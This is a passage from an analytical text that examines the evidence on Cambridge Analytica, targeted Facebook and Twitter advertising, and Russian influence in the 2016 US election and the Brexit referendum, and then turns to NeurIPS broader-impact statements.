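Cambridge Analytica, founded in December 2013, was part of the British SCL group of companies. *In the Matter of Cambridge Analytica, LLC* (2019), a complaint by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), describes Cambridge Analytica's dealings with Facebook data. The company wanted to sell campaigns a version of the Cambridge University research that predicted personality from Facebook Likes. It partnered with Aleksandr Kogan, a researcher at the university who already had a Facebook app. In April 2014, Facebook announced that apps would no longer be able to collect data on users' friends, but it gave existing apps another year, so Kogan's app could still collect this data, unlike a new app.

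The project had four steps:

1. In the summer of 2014, a survey company recruited Americans and paid them a few dollars each to answer questions about their personality and politics and connect the app to their Facebook account.
2. The app collected their Likes, along with the names, birth dates, locations and Likes of their friends.
3. Kogan trained a model to predict the survey answers from the Likes, then used it to score the friends, who had answered nothing.
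4. The partners matched the scored profiles to voter records.

About 250,000–270,000 people took part, and the app collected data on 50–65 million of their friends. At least 30 million of these participants and friends were identifiable Americans. Half of the participants at first refused to share their Facebook data, so the app began telling them that it would not download their names or other identifying information. It still collected their Facebook IDs, numbers that lead to their profiles. In December 2019, the FTC (2019) ruled that Cambridge Analytica had deceived people and ordered it to delete the data. The company had declared bankruptcy and never answered the complaint, so it did not contest these facts.

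The project cost just over $500,000, or nearly two cents per identifiable American. Paying 250,000 people $2 each to answer the survey would account for almost all of that, so the survey answers were probably the main expense, and a faster model would have saved very little.

Friendships were used mainly to reach more profiles. The official accounts describe predictions from Likes and other personal data, not from the politics of a person's friends.

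The project had a simple uncertainty model. Kogan gave each personality score a confidence level based on how many pages the person had liked, and generally wanted at least 10 Likes before trusting the score. Counting Likes measures the amount of evidence behind a score, but can't establish whether the scores are calibrated. Ten Likes is also little evidence compared with the study by Kosinski and colleagues, whose volunteers had about 170 each.

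### What the models could do

The best evidence on the models is a letter to Parliament from Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2020). Its investigators seized or obtained 42 computers, 31 servers and 700 terabytes of data, and tried to reconstruct what the company had done.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) found that Cambridge Analytica used mostly standard methods. Staff downloaded free machine-learning libraries, tried several types of model on each dataset and kept the most accurate. The models had some success in making predictions about the people whose data had trained them, but the ICO judged that accuracy on new people was "likely much lower". Internal messages showed that some staff doubted the accuracy of the predictions and worried about what the company was telling the public.

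| Claim | Record |
|---|---|
| The app would not collect identifying information | It collected participants' Facebook IDs and their friends' names |
| The company had over 5,000 data points on each of 230 million American adults | In the datasets that the ICO could list, someone who appeared in all of them had about 4,150. The voter and consumer files that covered the most people, 160 million, had about 550 |
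| The company matched Facebook advertisements to five personality traits | According to Hoferer and colleagues, it later corrected its website to say that it had divided people into audience segments |
| By April 2017, the company had deleted all the Facebook data it got from Kogan | Staff were still deleting copies around the time the chief executive signed the certificate, and later disagreed about how well the deletion had worked |

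Nobody has measured an effect of these models on votes. The ICO suspected that some of Kogan's data played a part in the presidential election, and it found signs that the company had used similar models with Republican National Committee data. But it could not determine whether any specific campaign had used Kogan's data. Estimating an effect would require a record of which people received a different message because of the model, and the investigators found none.

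The company already had voter files with about 50 facts on each of 160 million people. Kogan's personality scores could therefore have improved its targeting only if they were accurate enough to show who needed a different message.

### The campaigns on Facebook

Days after the election, a Facebook data scientist compared the two campaigns in an internal paper that Bloomberg later obtained. The Benton Institute's *Trump's Campaign Said It Was Better at Facebook. Facebook Agrees* and the news site Political Wire summarized Bloomberg's story, and the figures below come from those summaries. The last row is spending divided by the number of versions.

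| | Trump | Clinton |
|---|---|---|
| Spending on Facebook in the period studied | $44 million | $28 million |
| Share spent on advertisements asking for an action, such as donating | 84% | 56% |
| Versions of advertisements | 5.9 million | 66,000 |
| Average spending per version | $7 | $424 |

Other sources give different totals. The Benton Institute's summary, *What Facebook Isn't Saying About Trump's and Clinton's Campaign Ads*, puts Trump's Facebook spending at roughly $70 million. *Politics in the Facebook Era* (Liberini, Redoano and colleagues, 2018) cites election filings that imply Clinton spent about $20 million on all digital media, less than the $28 million Facebook recorded on its platform alone. All of these sources show that Trump relied on Facebook more heavily than Clinton did.

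The low spending per version suggests that the 5.9 million versions don't indicate extremely fine targeting, though they are often taken that way. At $10 per 1,000 views, the $7 spent per version pays for about 700 views. With 700 viewers for each of two versions, the standard error of the difference in vote choice would be about 2.7 percentage points, several times the likely effect of an advertisement. The campaign could see engagement but not how people voted, and it moved money to the versions that got the most engagement. This is a good way to find donors, which Facebook's data scientist identified as the Trump campaign's focus, but donors have usually already decided how to vote.

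Facebook also did much of the targeting itself. According to the internal paper, Trump's campaign made better use of the platform's ability to "optimize for outcomes", such as donations. This optimization relied on Facebook's own prediction model, which Clinton's campaign could use too.

A Facebook executive published price data in response to reports that the company had charged Trump less than Clinton for ads. According to Vanian (2018), in *Facebook Says Donald Trump Paid More for Online Ads Than Hillary Clinton*, Trump paid slightly more per thousand views on most days. The comparison is of limited use because the campaigns were buying different things for different audiences, and both factors affect the price in Facebook's auction.

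### The "Deterrence" list

In 2020, Britain's Channel 4 News obtained a database on almost 200 million Americans that Trump's 2016 campaign had used. It listed 3.5 million Black Americans under "Deterrence", a category the broadcaster described as people the campaign hoped would stay at home. According to the Channel 4 report quoted in Ms. Magazine's *The Deterrence Project* (2020), an algorithm had sorted millions of people in 16 battleground states into eight such audiences for tailored advertising. The Times of Israel's *Trump's 2016 team accused of deterring millions of Black Americans from voting* reports that Black people made up 61% of the Deterrence group in Georgia, about twice their share of the state's population.

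Cambridge Analytica built the database, according to The Washington Post's *Cambridge Analytica and the RNC suppressed Black voters in 2016*. Trump's re-election campaign called the report "fake news", and an aide who handled data in 2016 said the campaign never used the material.

The list is good evidence of how somebody classified voters, but it doesn't show which advertisements those voters saw. Facebook has not published the advertisements and targeting data needed to establish that. The targeting was also coarser than the size of the database suggests, because a model that scores people individually but sorts them into eight groups can support at most eight different messages. Better calibration would have mattered mainly for people near the border between two groups.

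### Inferring exposure from prices

Liberini and colleagues had no records of who saw which political ads, so they estimated exposure from ad prices. They collected daily Facebook prices for audiences defined by traits such as ideology, gender, race, education and location. Prices should rise when campaigns compete for an audience, so they treated high prices as a sign of heavy political advertising. They then matched the prices to 2,414 Americans whom a national election study had interviewed before and after the vote.

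The method relies on differences in interview dates, which it treats as random. Suppose two similar Republicans use Facebook every day, and one is interviewed eight weeks before the election and the other only two weeks before. The first has six more weeks of advertising between stating a preference and voting. If advertising works, the first should change more, and the gap should be wider than between two Republicans interviewed at those same times who don't use Facebook.

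In the 2018 working paper, exposure raised the probability of voting by 5–10% among core Republicans. Among regular Facebook users, it raised non-aligned voters' probability of choosing Trump by at least 5%. It did not benefit Clinton. The abstract of the published version, *Politics in the facebook era* (2025), instead emphasises that exposure made Democrats less likely to vote for Clinton, and made Republicans and residents of swing or traditionally Republican states more likely to switch to Trump. Both versions conclude that Trump benefited, but they differ on which voters were affected, which is a reason for caution.

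The design's weakest part is its measure of exposure. Prices also rise when shops or Senate candidates compete for the same audience, and a high price doesn't show whose advertisements people saw. Someone who spends six more weeks on Facebook also sees six more weeks of news and friends' posts, which non-users miss, and the method can't separate the effects of these from those of paid advertising. The estimated effects are also large compared with the results of the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, which found no detectable change in turnout.

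Hoferer and colleagues fitted their theoretical model of activists on a network to polls from the 2016 race and found that an advantage in targeting alone was "consistent with" a Trump victory. However, more activists or more persuasive ones would also raise a candidate's share in the same model, so the fit shows only that better targeting could explain the result.

### Russian advertisements

The IRA bought advertisements as well as posting for free. Liberini and colleagues cite reports of more than 3,000 advertisements linked to Russia, which an estimated 10 million people saw. In one, the IRA used the name of a Black American group to tell readers to boycott the election. According to *Targeted digital voter suppression efforts likely decrease voter turnout*, the IRA targeted it by selecting interests from Facebook's menu, such as "Martin Luther King, Jr.", "Malcolm X" and "African American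 history".

Anyone with an advertising account could select these terms. Facebook had already sorted users by interest, so the IRA did not need to predict any individual's race or politics.

The timing of the advertisements may have mattered more than how precisely they were targeted. Kim (2018) found that seemingly non-political advertisements outnumbered political ones by about two to one from February to July 2016, and that political ones then replaced them. She suggests that the early advertisements recruited an audience for later use. One set, aimed at people interested in Black history, included an item about the world's largest afro, created on 18 October, and a call to vote for the Green candidate Jill Stein, created on 3 November. People who followed a page because of a seemingly non-political advertisement would have seen its later posts without the page paying to advertise them.

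### Advertisements that discouraged voting

The voter suppression study led by Kim is the most direct attempt to measure the effects of such advertisements. It covers all groups that ran them without reporting to election regulators, including the IRA. For the last six weeks of the campaign, volunteers used software that recorded every advertisement on their screens. The researchers combined these records with a survey of 10,441 people and public voting records. They identified 59,771 suppression advertisements of four types: calls for a boycott, false information about voting, promotion of third-party candidates, and attacks on a candidate from that candidate's own side.

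The evidence on targeting is fairly strong. UW–Madison's *Research shows social media advertising suppresses voting in targeted communities* reports that non-white users in the targeted areas saw four times as many of these advertisements as their white neighbours, and nearly ten times as many as white people in mostly white counties outside the battleground states. This pattern doesn't show how much of the skew the sponsors chose, since Facebook's delivery algorithm can also skew who sees an advertisement.

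To estimate the effect on turnout, the researchers used entropy balancing, which reweights the people who saw no suppression advertisements so that, as a group, they match those who did on 35 characteristics, including party, income and past voting. After this adjustment, 65.89% of the exposed group voted, compared with 67.75% of the unexposed group, a difference of 1.86 percentage points with a standard error of about 0.7.

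The study's strengths include recording what each person's screen displayed, using official voting records instead of self-reports, and passing a placebo test on turnout in 2012, before anyone could have seen the advertisements.

But the result depends on the comparison group. The exposed group's turnout was lower than that of people who saw other political advertisements, but not significantly so. It also did not differ significantly from that of people who saw no political advertisements. Splitting the comparison group makes each estimate noisier, which may explain part of this. Ordinary campaigns may also advertise to people they expect to vote, in which case the unexposed group would have higher turnout even if suppression advertisements did nothing.

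The researchers argue that self-selection is not a problem because advertisers, not users, choose who sees an advertisement. Yet the targeting used interests that Facebook inferred from people's activity on the site, and the delivery algorithm also predicts who will respond. Someone losing faith in politics might click on cynical posts, attract advertisements that call for a boycott, and stay at home for reasons that predate both the clicks and the advertisements. The 35 characteristics capture only part of such a change.

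The measure of turnout also has problems. A voter file lists people who voted, so someone missing from it may have stayed at home or may not have been matched to their record. The researchers used a statistical model to fill these gaps. Turnout also doesn't capture changes in vote choice. If an advertisement persuaded a Clinton supporter to vote for Stein, that person would still count as having voted, even though Clinton lost a vote.

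The largest numbers need the most care:

- The university's media brief equates the average effect with 4.7 million fewer votes. That is 1.9% of all American adults, whether or not they saw a suppression advertisement. The same arithmetic appears in the paper's figure of 4.9 million for Clinton's national lead, which is 2% of all adults and not of votes.
- The widely reported gap of 14.2% compares exposed non-white people in mostly non-white counties of battleground states with unexposed white people in mostly white counties elsewhere. The groups differ in race and place as well as in what they saw, and white turnout was about 12 points higher nationally in any case.
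- Within the targeted group, exposed people voted 17.3 points less often than unexposed people. This is the relevant comparison, but the researchers acknowledge that some subgroup estimates are imprecise. For scale, Facebook's 2010 reminder with pictures of friends raised turnout by 0.39 points.

A 17-point effect from a few advertisements would be extraordinary. *Big if true* (Gelman, Bullock and Sood, 2026) questions a line of research that portrays voters as easily swayed by minor stimuli. Kim told The Badger Herald, a student newspaper, that the study was a "smoking gun", but the paper's own warning that its causal conclusions require caution is the better reading.

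### Russian posts on Twitter

Most of the IRA's activity was unpaid. In *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter*, Eady, Paskhalis and colleagues (2023) measured how much of it reached ordinary users. They surveyed 1,496 Americans in April and October 2016, asked them after the election how they had voted, and collected the posts of every account the respondents followed. They counted a Russian post in someone's feed as an exposure, whether or not the person read it.

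An estimated 32 million Americans had at least one post from the Russian influence campaign in their Twitter feeds. But 1% of users received 70% of the exposures, and strong Republicans received about nine times as many as Democrats or independents. In the last month of the campaign, the average user's feed contained about 4 Russian posts a day, compared with 106 from national news media and 35 from politicians. Most of the Russian posts reached feeds because ordinary users had retweeted them. Homophily, the tendency of people to connect with others like them, would produce this concentration among strong Republicans, most of whom already supported Trump.

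Eady and colleagues then found no meaningful relationship between each person's exposure and changes in their opinions on issues, how far apart they thought the candidates were, or their vote choice. The estimated effect on voting for Trump was −0.18 percentage points, with a 90% interval from −1.15 to 0.78.

They compare this interval with Trump's margin of 0.77 points in Wisconsin, which they call his closest state, but Michigan was closer, at 0.27. A fairer comparison doubles the interval, because each switch from Clinton to Trump counts twice in the margin, and then multiplies it by the share of adults who used Twitter, about 21%. If Twitter users voted at the same rate as everyone else and lived evenly across the country, the upper end of the interval would move the margin by 0.78 × 2 × 0.21, or about 0.33 points. That could have changed the result in Michigan, but not in Pennsylvania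 or Wisconsin, and Clinton needed all three states to win.

The data is observational, so even this upper limit could be wrong. Exposure was heaviest among committed Republicans, and the results don't show how the same posts would have affected undecided voters. The study also excludes the hacking of Democrats' emails and Russian content on Facebook, which 126 million people may have seen over two years.

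Ruck and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion from totals over time. According to the suppression paper, they found that every 25,000 additional retweets of IRA accounts predicted a one-point rise in Trump's polling. A news event that helped Trump could have increased both the retweets and his polling, and retweets by strong supporters are little evidence of whether anyone changed their mind.

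Eady and colleagues suggest that the Russian campaign's largest effect may have been to persuade Americans that it had worked, weakening trust in the election.

### A margin of 78,000 votes

Trump won Michigan by 0.27% of the vote, Pennsylvania by 0.72% and Wisconsin by 0.77%. His combined margin was 78,000 votes, about 0.56% of the roughly 14 million cast in the three states. Clinton would have won if about 39,000 Trump voters in the right places, or one in 360 voters across the three states, had chosen her instead. An advertising campaign that moved a small fraction of a percent of voters could therefore have decided the election.

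The possibility that a campaign changed the result doesn't make it likely that any particular campaign did. If suppression advertisements lowered turnout by 1.86 percentage points among the Clinton supporters who saw them, they would have had to reach about 4.2 million supporters to remove 78,000 votes in the three states, where only 6.6 million people voted for her. The advertisements would have needed either an extremely wide reach or a much larger effect on a smaller group.

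The available studies can't establish whether advertisements had a decisive effect because their errors are as large as the effect in question. An estimate with a standard error of 0.7 points can't distinguish an effect of 0.56 points from zero. More participants would reduce the random error but not the bias. If the people who saw an advertisement were already half a point less likely to vote for an unrecorded reason, the comparison would show a decisive effect where none existed. A bias in the other direction would hide a real effect.

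Random assignment would have removed that bias. With turnout near 65%, an experiment needs about 114,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.56 percentage points. That is feasible, since the 2020 experiment on Acronym's advertising was larger. But somebody has to withhold the advertisements from randomly chosen voters during the campaign. No such comparison exists for the 2016 advertisements in these three states, and better analysis of the surviving records can't create one.

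## Evidence from the 2016 UK referendum on the European Union

On 23 June 2016, 51.9% of voters chose to leave the European Union and 48.1% to remain. Leave won by about 1.27 million votes, so the result would have been reversed if about 635,000 people, 1.9% of voters, had switched sides. In the American election five months later, 39,000 people switching sides in three states would have changed the result, or 0.28% of the votes cast there. An advertising campaign that decided the referendum would therefore have needed to sway nearly seven times as large a share of voters as one that decided the American election in those states.

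The official Leave campaign, Vote Leave, hired the company AggregateIQ (AIQ). Popular accounts instead claim that a different company, Cambridge Analytica, swung the referendum with Facebook data.

### Vote Leave and AggregateIQ

AIQ is a Canadian firm that builds campaign software and places online advertisements. Four pro-Leave groups hired it, and its chief executive said they had approached it independently. *Disinformation and 'fake news'* (House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee, 2019) reports that AIQ received £2.9 million from Vote Leave, £625,000 from the youth group BeLeave, £100,000 from Veterans for Britain and £32,000 from Northern Ireland's Democratic Unionist Party (DUP).

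Only part of this money went to Facebook. The ICO's *Investigation into the use of data analytics in political campaigns* (2018) puts the payments for Vote Leave's Facebook advertisements at about $2 million (£1.5 million). The £2.7 million figure in the BBC's *Vote Leave's targeted Brexit ads released by Facebook* is probably closer to what Vote Leave paid AIQ.

Published counts of the advertisements also differ, mainly because AIQ created many that never ran.

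| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Advertisements AIQ created for the four groups | 2,823, including 2,529 for Vote Leave |
| Advertisements AIQ ran for referendum pages, February to 23 June | 1,390 |
| Advertisements Vote Leave ran, 19 April to 20 June | 1,034 |
| Advertisements Facebook gave to the committee in 2018 | 1,433 or nearly 1,600, depending on the news report |
| Views of the advertisements in that release | More than 169 million |

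The 1,390 advertisements that ran averaged about 120,000 views each. Chakelian (2018), in *Facebook releases Brexit campaign ads for the fake news inquiry*, reports that the release contained just over 130 artworks, which means that many of the advertisements were variations on the same picture. The BBC originally reported that fewer than 1,000 people had seen some of the released advertisements and called this microtargeting. It withdrew the example after Vote Leave's former chief executive said that those advertisements had never run.

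### How Vote Leave chose its audiences

Vote Leave gave AIQ personal data, which AIQ used to build what Facebook calls lookalike audiences. For these, a campaign uploads a list of people, and Facebook's model finds other users who resemble them. Some of AIQ's other campaigns used only Facebook's standard targeting options of age, gender, location and interests. The ICO counted 218 Vote Leave advertisements aimed at uploaded email addresses, about a fifth of the number the campaign ran.

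With a lookalike audience, the platform predicts which users resemble the people on a list the advertiser supplies. Vote Leave could therefore use one without modelling the social graph, as long as it had a good list. Its own model could have improved the list, but Facebook would still have made the predictions about individuals.

In its closing letter, the ICO adds that voters "were split into categories of persuadability" and targeted on that basis. This is the closest the official documents come to describing the third step of the chain, deciding whom to contact. But the ICO doesn't explain how voters were assigned to the categories. Estimating persuadability takes an experiment. If the categories only separated undecided voters from committed ones, they measured indecision, which is easier to measure but less useful.

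Vote Leave collected part of the data through a competition that offered £50 million to anyone who could predict the result of all 51 matches in the 2016 European football championship. Entrants gave their name, address, email address, telephone number and voting intention. Dominic Cummings, who directed the campaign, wrote afterwards that the aim was to collect data on people who usually ignore politics.

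The campaign was unlikely to pay out. Each of the 36 group matches had three possible results and each of the 15 knockout matches had two, so the odds of guessing all 51 correctly at random were about 1 in 5 × 10²¹. The committee's figure of 1 in 9.2 quintillion would be right for 63 games with two outcomes each. An insurance policy covered the prize.

The competition was a cheap way for a campaign to collect labels for training a model, because each entrant stated a preference and gave the details needed to find them on Facebook. As with other volunteered labels, the entrants were not typical of the electorate.

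The committee also examined a large store of AIQ's code that a security researcher, Chris Vickery, had found unprotected online. It included scripts that attached Facebook account numbers to the profiles of British voters, and software that could match photographs on websites to Facebook profiles. Debugging logs showed that somebody had run some of the tools, but the committee acknowledged that it did not know how much AIQ had used them. One tool for collecting LinkedIn data had a log from October 2017, more than a year after the vote.

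### What people saw

Many of the advertisements were tailored to broad groups. According to the BBC, older voters tended to see claims about the cost of EU membership, and more than 140 advertisements mentioned the disputed claim that Britain sent the EU £350 million a week that could go to the health service instead. An advertisement about Barack Obama's warning on trade deals went heavily to people over 65. Others appealed to animal lovers and tea drinkers, and one appeared to suggest that the whole population of Turkey was coming to Britain.

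Some of this content was misleading and some was targeted, but the best-known claim, the £350 million figure, didn't depend on targeting, because Vote Leave painted it on the side of its campaign bus.

An advertisement's sponsor can be a poor guide to its audience. Of the DUP's 40 advertisements, 24 were seen mainly in England, where the party doesn't stand for election. All 24 appeared in the last three days of the campaign.

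The release also can't show whether the Obama advertisement went to older people because Vote Leave chose them or because Facebook's delivery algorithm did.

### The spending offences

The Electoral Commission, which regulates campaign spending in Britain, investigated whether BeLeave was really a separate campaign and concluded in July 2018 that Vote Leave and BeLeave had worked to a common plan without declaring it. This put Vote Leave nearly £500,000 over its legal limit, according to Queen Mary University of London's *Dr Caroline Morris discusses the Electoral Commision's investigation into Vote Leave campaign*. BeLeave had spent more than £675,000 against a limit of £10,000, and DW's *Brexit campaign accused of breaching spending rules* (2018) reports that the money went to AIQ.

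The Electoral Commission fined Vote Leave £41,000 for three offences and £20,000 for a fourth (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2019). It also fined BeLeave's founder, Darren Grimes, £20,000, but he won his appeal (Pack, *Vote Leave campaign broke law finds Electoral Commission*).

Investigators disagreed for longer about whether the groups had shared data. Facebook found three audiences that both groups had used to set up advertisements: an uploaded file named "50million_remains", a lookalike audience, and visitors to a Vote Leave website. A news article archived by News Sniffer, a site that tracks changes to published stories, reports that BeLeave created 16 advertisements using these audiences but ran none of them. The committee's interim report said that BeLeave had used datasets covering the "exact same audiences". Vote Leave called this statement misleading in *Vote Leave's letter to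 Fake News Chair Damian Collins*, which BrexitCentral published.

AIQ later told the ICO that a junior employee had selected the audiences by mistake while creating BeLeave's account, and that the company had corrected this the next day. The ICO found no other sign of data sharing. The Commission's finding about joint spending doesn't establish that the campaigns shared data.

### Leave.EU and the Remain campaign

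Leave.EU was a rival Leave campaign founded by the businessman Arron Banks. Its proven data offences involved Banks's insurance company, Eldon. In September 2015, Leave.EU staff sent a newsletter to more than 319,000 addresses on Eldon's customer database, which Eldon attributed to an error in managing an email system. More than a million further unlawful emails advertised insurance to Leave.EU's subscribers in 2017. In *Leave.EU Group Ltd and Eldon Insurance Services Ltd -v- Information Commissioner* (2021), the Upper Tribunal dismissed the two organisations' appeals against the ICO.

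These cases matter for privacy law but have little bearing on the referendum result, because one mailing went out nine months before the vote and the others advertised insurance after it. The Electoral Commission separately fined Leave.EU £70,000 for failing to declare at least £77,380 of spending, according to PoliticsHome's *Pro-Brexit Leave.EU group fined £70,000 for breaching referendum spending rules*.

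The official Remain campaign, Britain Stronger in Europe, also used predictive modelling. It bought electoral register data from the Liberal Democrats, who had added telephone numbers to some records. According to the ICO, the party also worked with the campaign to model likely voting intentions from the register. This modelling resembles an American support score more closely than anything the ICO describes for Vote Leave.

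Facebook's 2018 release covered only Leave advertisements. Cowan (2018), in *Why it's time to shine a light on 'dark ads' online*, asked Facebook to publish Remain's as well. Without them, nobody can compare how narrowly the two sides targeted their advertisements, or tell whether the effects offset each other.

### Cambridge Analytica's part

The ICO concluded that Cambridge Analytica was not involved in the referendum beyond some early enquiries about membership data from the UK Independence Party (UKIP). The personality data that Aleksandr Kogan had sold the company covered American voters, so the ICO judged that nobody could have used it in the referendum. Kogan's app also collected information on at least a million British users, although only about 1,000 to 1,800 had installed it. Investigators found signs of a 2014 plan to target British voters in the same way, but it apparently went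 no further.

The letter is somewhat inconsistent. Its summary mentions only initial enquiries, but according to an annex, the company did appear to do "a limited amount of work" for Leave.EU on the UKIP data. Both versions describe much less involvement than the accusation, also reported in the BBC's *Cambridge Analytica 'not involved' in Brexit referendum, says watchdog*, that the company used millions of people's Facebook data in the Brexit campaign.

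Much of that story came from the people involved. A Cambridge Analytica director appeared at a Leave.EU press conference in November 2015. Leave.EU's representatives said in 2016 that the company had worked for them, and senior Cambridge Analytica staff said the same. When the ICO demanded evidence, both sides said they had only held preliminary discussions. Leave.EU listed four meetings, including the press conference. The ICO accepted this account.

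The remaining suspicion concerns AIQ, which had built software for Cambridge Analytica's parent, SCL. SCL provided about 80% of AIQ's revenue between 2013 and mid-2015, and an SCL employee was listed as a contact for one of AIQ's Facebook advertising accounts. The ICO treated AIQ and SCL as separate companies with a contract. The Commons committee thought the relationship was closer and asked whether Kogan's data could have reached the Leave campaigns through AIQ.

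Facebook compared the email addresses in Vote Leave's audiences with the accounts in Kogan's data. The overlap was no greater than chance would produce, which is reasonable evidence against direct reuse of Kogan's list. The comparison can't rule out the use of something else derived from his data, but neither inquiry found anything of that kind.

Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2020) objected to news coverage of the ICO's conclusion. It argued that informed critics had never alleged a link between Cambridge Analytica and the Leave campaigns, and that the ICO's letter was limited in scope. The second point is fair, because the ICO investigated the use of personal data and didn't try to measure influence on votes.

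### Russian interference and automated accounts

Parliament's Intelligence and Security Committee, which oversees Britain's intelligence agencies, reported in July 2020 that it had received no post-referendum assessment of whether Russia had tried to interfere. It recommended that the agencies produce one. The government replied that it had seen no evidence of successful interference and that a retrospective assessment was unnecessary. American agencies had published an assessment of Russian interference within about two months of the 2016 presidential election.

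The government's statement is weak evidence that nothing happened, because an agency that hasn't looked for interference usually won't have seen any. The ICO passed reports of possible Russian access to data connected with its investigation to the National Crime Agency, and it found no further evidence of Russian involvement on Cambridge Analytica's servers.

Howard and Kollanyi collected about 1.5 million tweets from one week of June 2016 and found that less than 1% of the accounts had posted almost a third of them. Posting at that rate suggests automation, though some committed people also post constantly. Bastos and Mercea found 13,493 accounts that tweeted about the referendum and disappeared soon after it. Accounts can disappear because their operator has finished with them or because Twitter has removed them for spam, so the disappearances don't show who ran the accounts.

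Both studies measured activity. Gorodnichenko, Pham and Talavera went further and estimated that automated accounts could have added 1.76 percentage points to Leave's share of the vote. Without those points, Leave would still have won with about 50.1%. The estimate shouldn't be taken at face value, because it treats a correlation between tweets and votes as causal, and places where people tweet in favour of leaving would vote to leave with or without bots.

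### Did the advertising change the result?

There appear to be no randomised or quasi-experimental estimates of the effect of the referendum's online advertising. Elizabeth Denham, then Information Commissioner, wrote in a foreword that "we may never know" whether anyone was unknowingly influenced. The Society for Computers and Law quotes the foreword in *ICO Report on its Investigation into the Use of Data Analytics* (2018).

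The alternative is to use an estimate from elsewhere, such as the 2020 experiment by Allcott and colleagues, in which $1,000 of Facebook and Instagram advertising produced about 14 net votes, with an upper limit of 30. At those rates, Vote Leave's $2 million would have produced 28,000 net votes, or at most 60,000, compared with Leave's lead of 1.27 million. Even if BeLeave's £675,000 had all been spent on Facebook advertisements, it would have produced roughly 12,500 net votes, about 1% of the lead.

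The referendum may have been easier to influence than a presidential race, because the main parties were divided and party loyalty was a poorer guide to how people would vote. But to change the result, Vote Leave's advertisements would have needed to be about 45 times as effective per dollar as in the American estimate.

Estimating the effect from advertisement views gives a much wider range. For Leave's advertisements to have accounted for the whole margin, they would have had to switch one voter for every 266 views. The lowest expert guess about how much of the effect measured in surveys carries over to real life implies about one vote per 2,000 views, or 85,000 votes from 169 million views. The median guess implies 1.2 million votes, more than enough to account for the margin. The median figure is certainly too high because it assumes that a fifth view of the same advertisement persuades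 as well as the first, but nobody has the data to say by how much. The estimate from spending deserves more weight because it comes from real voters in a real election.

Campaigners' own claims add little to the evidence. Cummings wrote that Vote Leave had served about a billion targeted advertisements, mostly on Facebook, but Facebook's release contains at least 169 million views. Facebook reported views as ranges, and the upper end for the DUP's late advertisements was about twice the lower end, so the true total could be perhaps 360 million. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as different counting methods, but it is a reason not to accept such figures without records.

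Cummings also gave AIQ a testimonial, which it displayed on its website, saying that Vote Leave couldn't have won without it. Theresa Hong, who worked on Donald Trump's digital campaign, said that his campaign couldn't have won without Facebook. But both campaigns also used many other methods, and somebody who directed a winning campaign can't observe what the result would have been without one of them.

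Critics of Vote Leave also have difficulty showing that its unlawful spending changed the result. The Independent's *Vote Leave fined and referred to police over Brexit campaign spending* reports that Christopher Wylie, the former Cambridge Analytica employee who exposed its use of Facebook data, told MPs that the result could have been different without what he considered cheating. His claim is hard to dispute because he asserted only that a different result was possible. The Electoral Commission established that money was spent unlawfully, but its investigation had no means of counting the votes gained by that spending.

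### What each country can still find out

British and American researchers have almost opposite gaps in their records. The Leave advertisements are public, along with rough figures for how often they appeared and to which age groups. Nobody has published the equivalent for the 5.9 million versions of Trump's advertisements. But American researchers had volunteers whose software recorded the advertisements on their screens, a panel of Twitter users interviewed before and after the vote, and public records of who had voted. They could therefore compare people who saw particular messages with people who didn't, although exposure was not randomly assigned.

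No data on which individuals saw which advertisements became public for the referendum. Researchers can count how many times an advertisement about Turkey appeared, but they can't find the people who saw it and ask how they voted. By the 2017 British general election, the organisation Who Targets Me was collecting Facebook advertisements. *Facebook election advertising* (Anstead, Magalhães and colleagues, 2025) used the organisation's dataset to study whether particular voters saw particular kinds of message.

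Some missing records may still exist, including the Remain advertisements on Facebook's servers and Vote Leave's persuadability categories. Publishing them would show how each campaign chose its audiences and whether Vote Leave's categories were more than a list of undecided voters. We still would not know what those voters would have done without seeing the advertisements, because neither campaign is known to have withheld its advertisements from a random group.

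## What researchers can decide before they publish

Researchers who build graph models decide what to test, what to release and what to warn readers about, though they can't control how a campaign uses the models. Since 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has asked authors to account for some of those decisions.

### From impact statement to checklist

In 2020, NeurIPS required every paper to include a section on its broader impact, covering good and bad consequences for society. The section didn't count towards the page limit, and researchers whose work was very theoretical could write that it was not applicable. *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements* (Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos, 2021) points out that the organisers sent mixed signals. They said they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement,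 but also that they might reject papers for ethical reasons.

The requirement lasted one year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, explain that authors had wanted more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist, which included a question about whether they had discussed potential negative effects on society, such as disinformation or surveillance. They could put the discussion anywhere in the paper, but it had to fit within the page limit, which the organisers raised from eight pages to nine. Answering "no" was not a reason for rejection. ACL Rolling Review, which handles papers on language processing, based its checklist largely on this one.

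NeurIPS (2026) still requires the checklist but not a separate impact section. Under its code of ethics, authors should say whether their approach could help someone impersonate public figures and influence political processes. The code also rules out using surveillance to predict "gender, race, sexuality, or other protected characteristics". It doesn't name political opinions, which only some legal systems protect.

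Reviewers can flag a paper for an ethics committee, which can comment on it but can't reject it. The programme chairs can reject it in extreme cases. The conference allows authors to post their papers online before review, so this process often comes too late to keep a method private. Authors therefore make their most important choices before they post.

### What authors wrote

Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021), in *AI Ethics Statements*, collected the statements from all 1,898 papers accepted in 2020. The statements averaged 169 words. About 10% of papers effectively opted out, including 25% of theory papers and 24% of optimisation papers, but only 2% of applications papers. Statements in the 11 papers on network analysis averaged 236 words. Synonyms for "positive" appeared more often than synonyms for "negative" (4.6 times per statement compared with 3.6), although the researchers call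 this a crude measure. In a small survey they cite, most authors had spent less than two hours on their statement, and nearly half less than one.

Nanayakkara and colleagues read 300 of the statements and sorted them by theme. About 24% discussed bias and 19% privacy, but only 6% discussed effects on the media, mainly misinformation. Efficiency came up in 30%, usually as a technical benefit, but Alvarez-Melis and Fusi warned that greater efficiency could harm privacy in unexpected ways. When a paper's contribution is a more efficient uncertainty model, that efficiency is also the source of the risk, so an author who lists it only as a benefit has missed the main concern.

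Nanayakkara and colleagues think that authors mostly wrote the statements at the end of their projects, partly because the organisers announced the requirement late. By then the authors had chosen their data and methods. One year of statements written at short notice is weak evidence about what such a requirement could achieve.

### A direct path or a generic method

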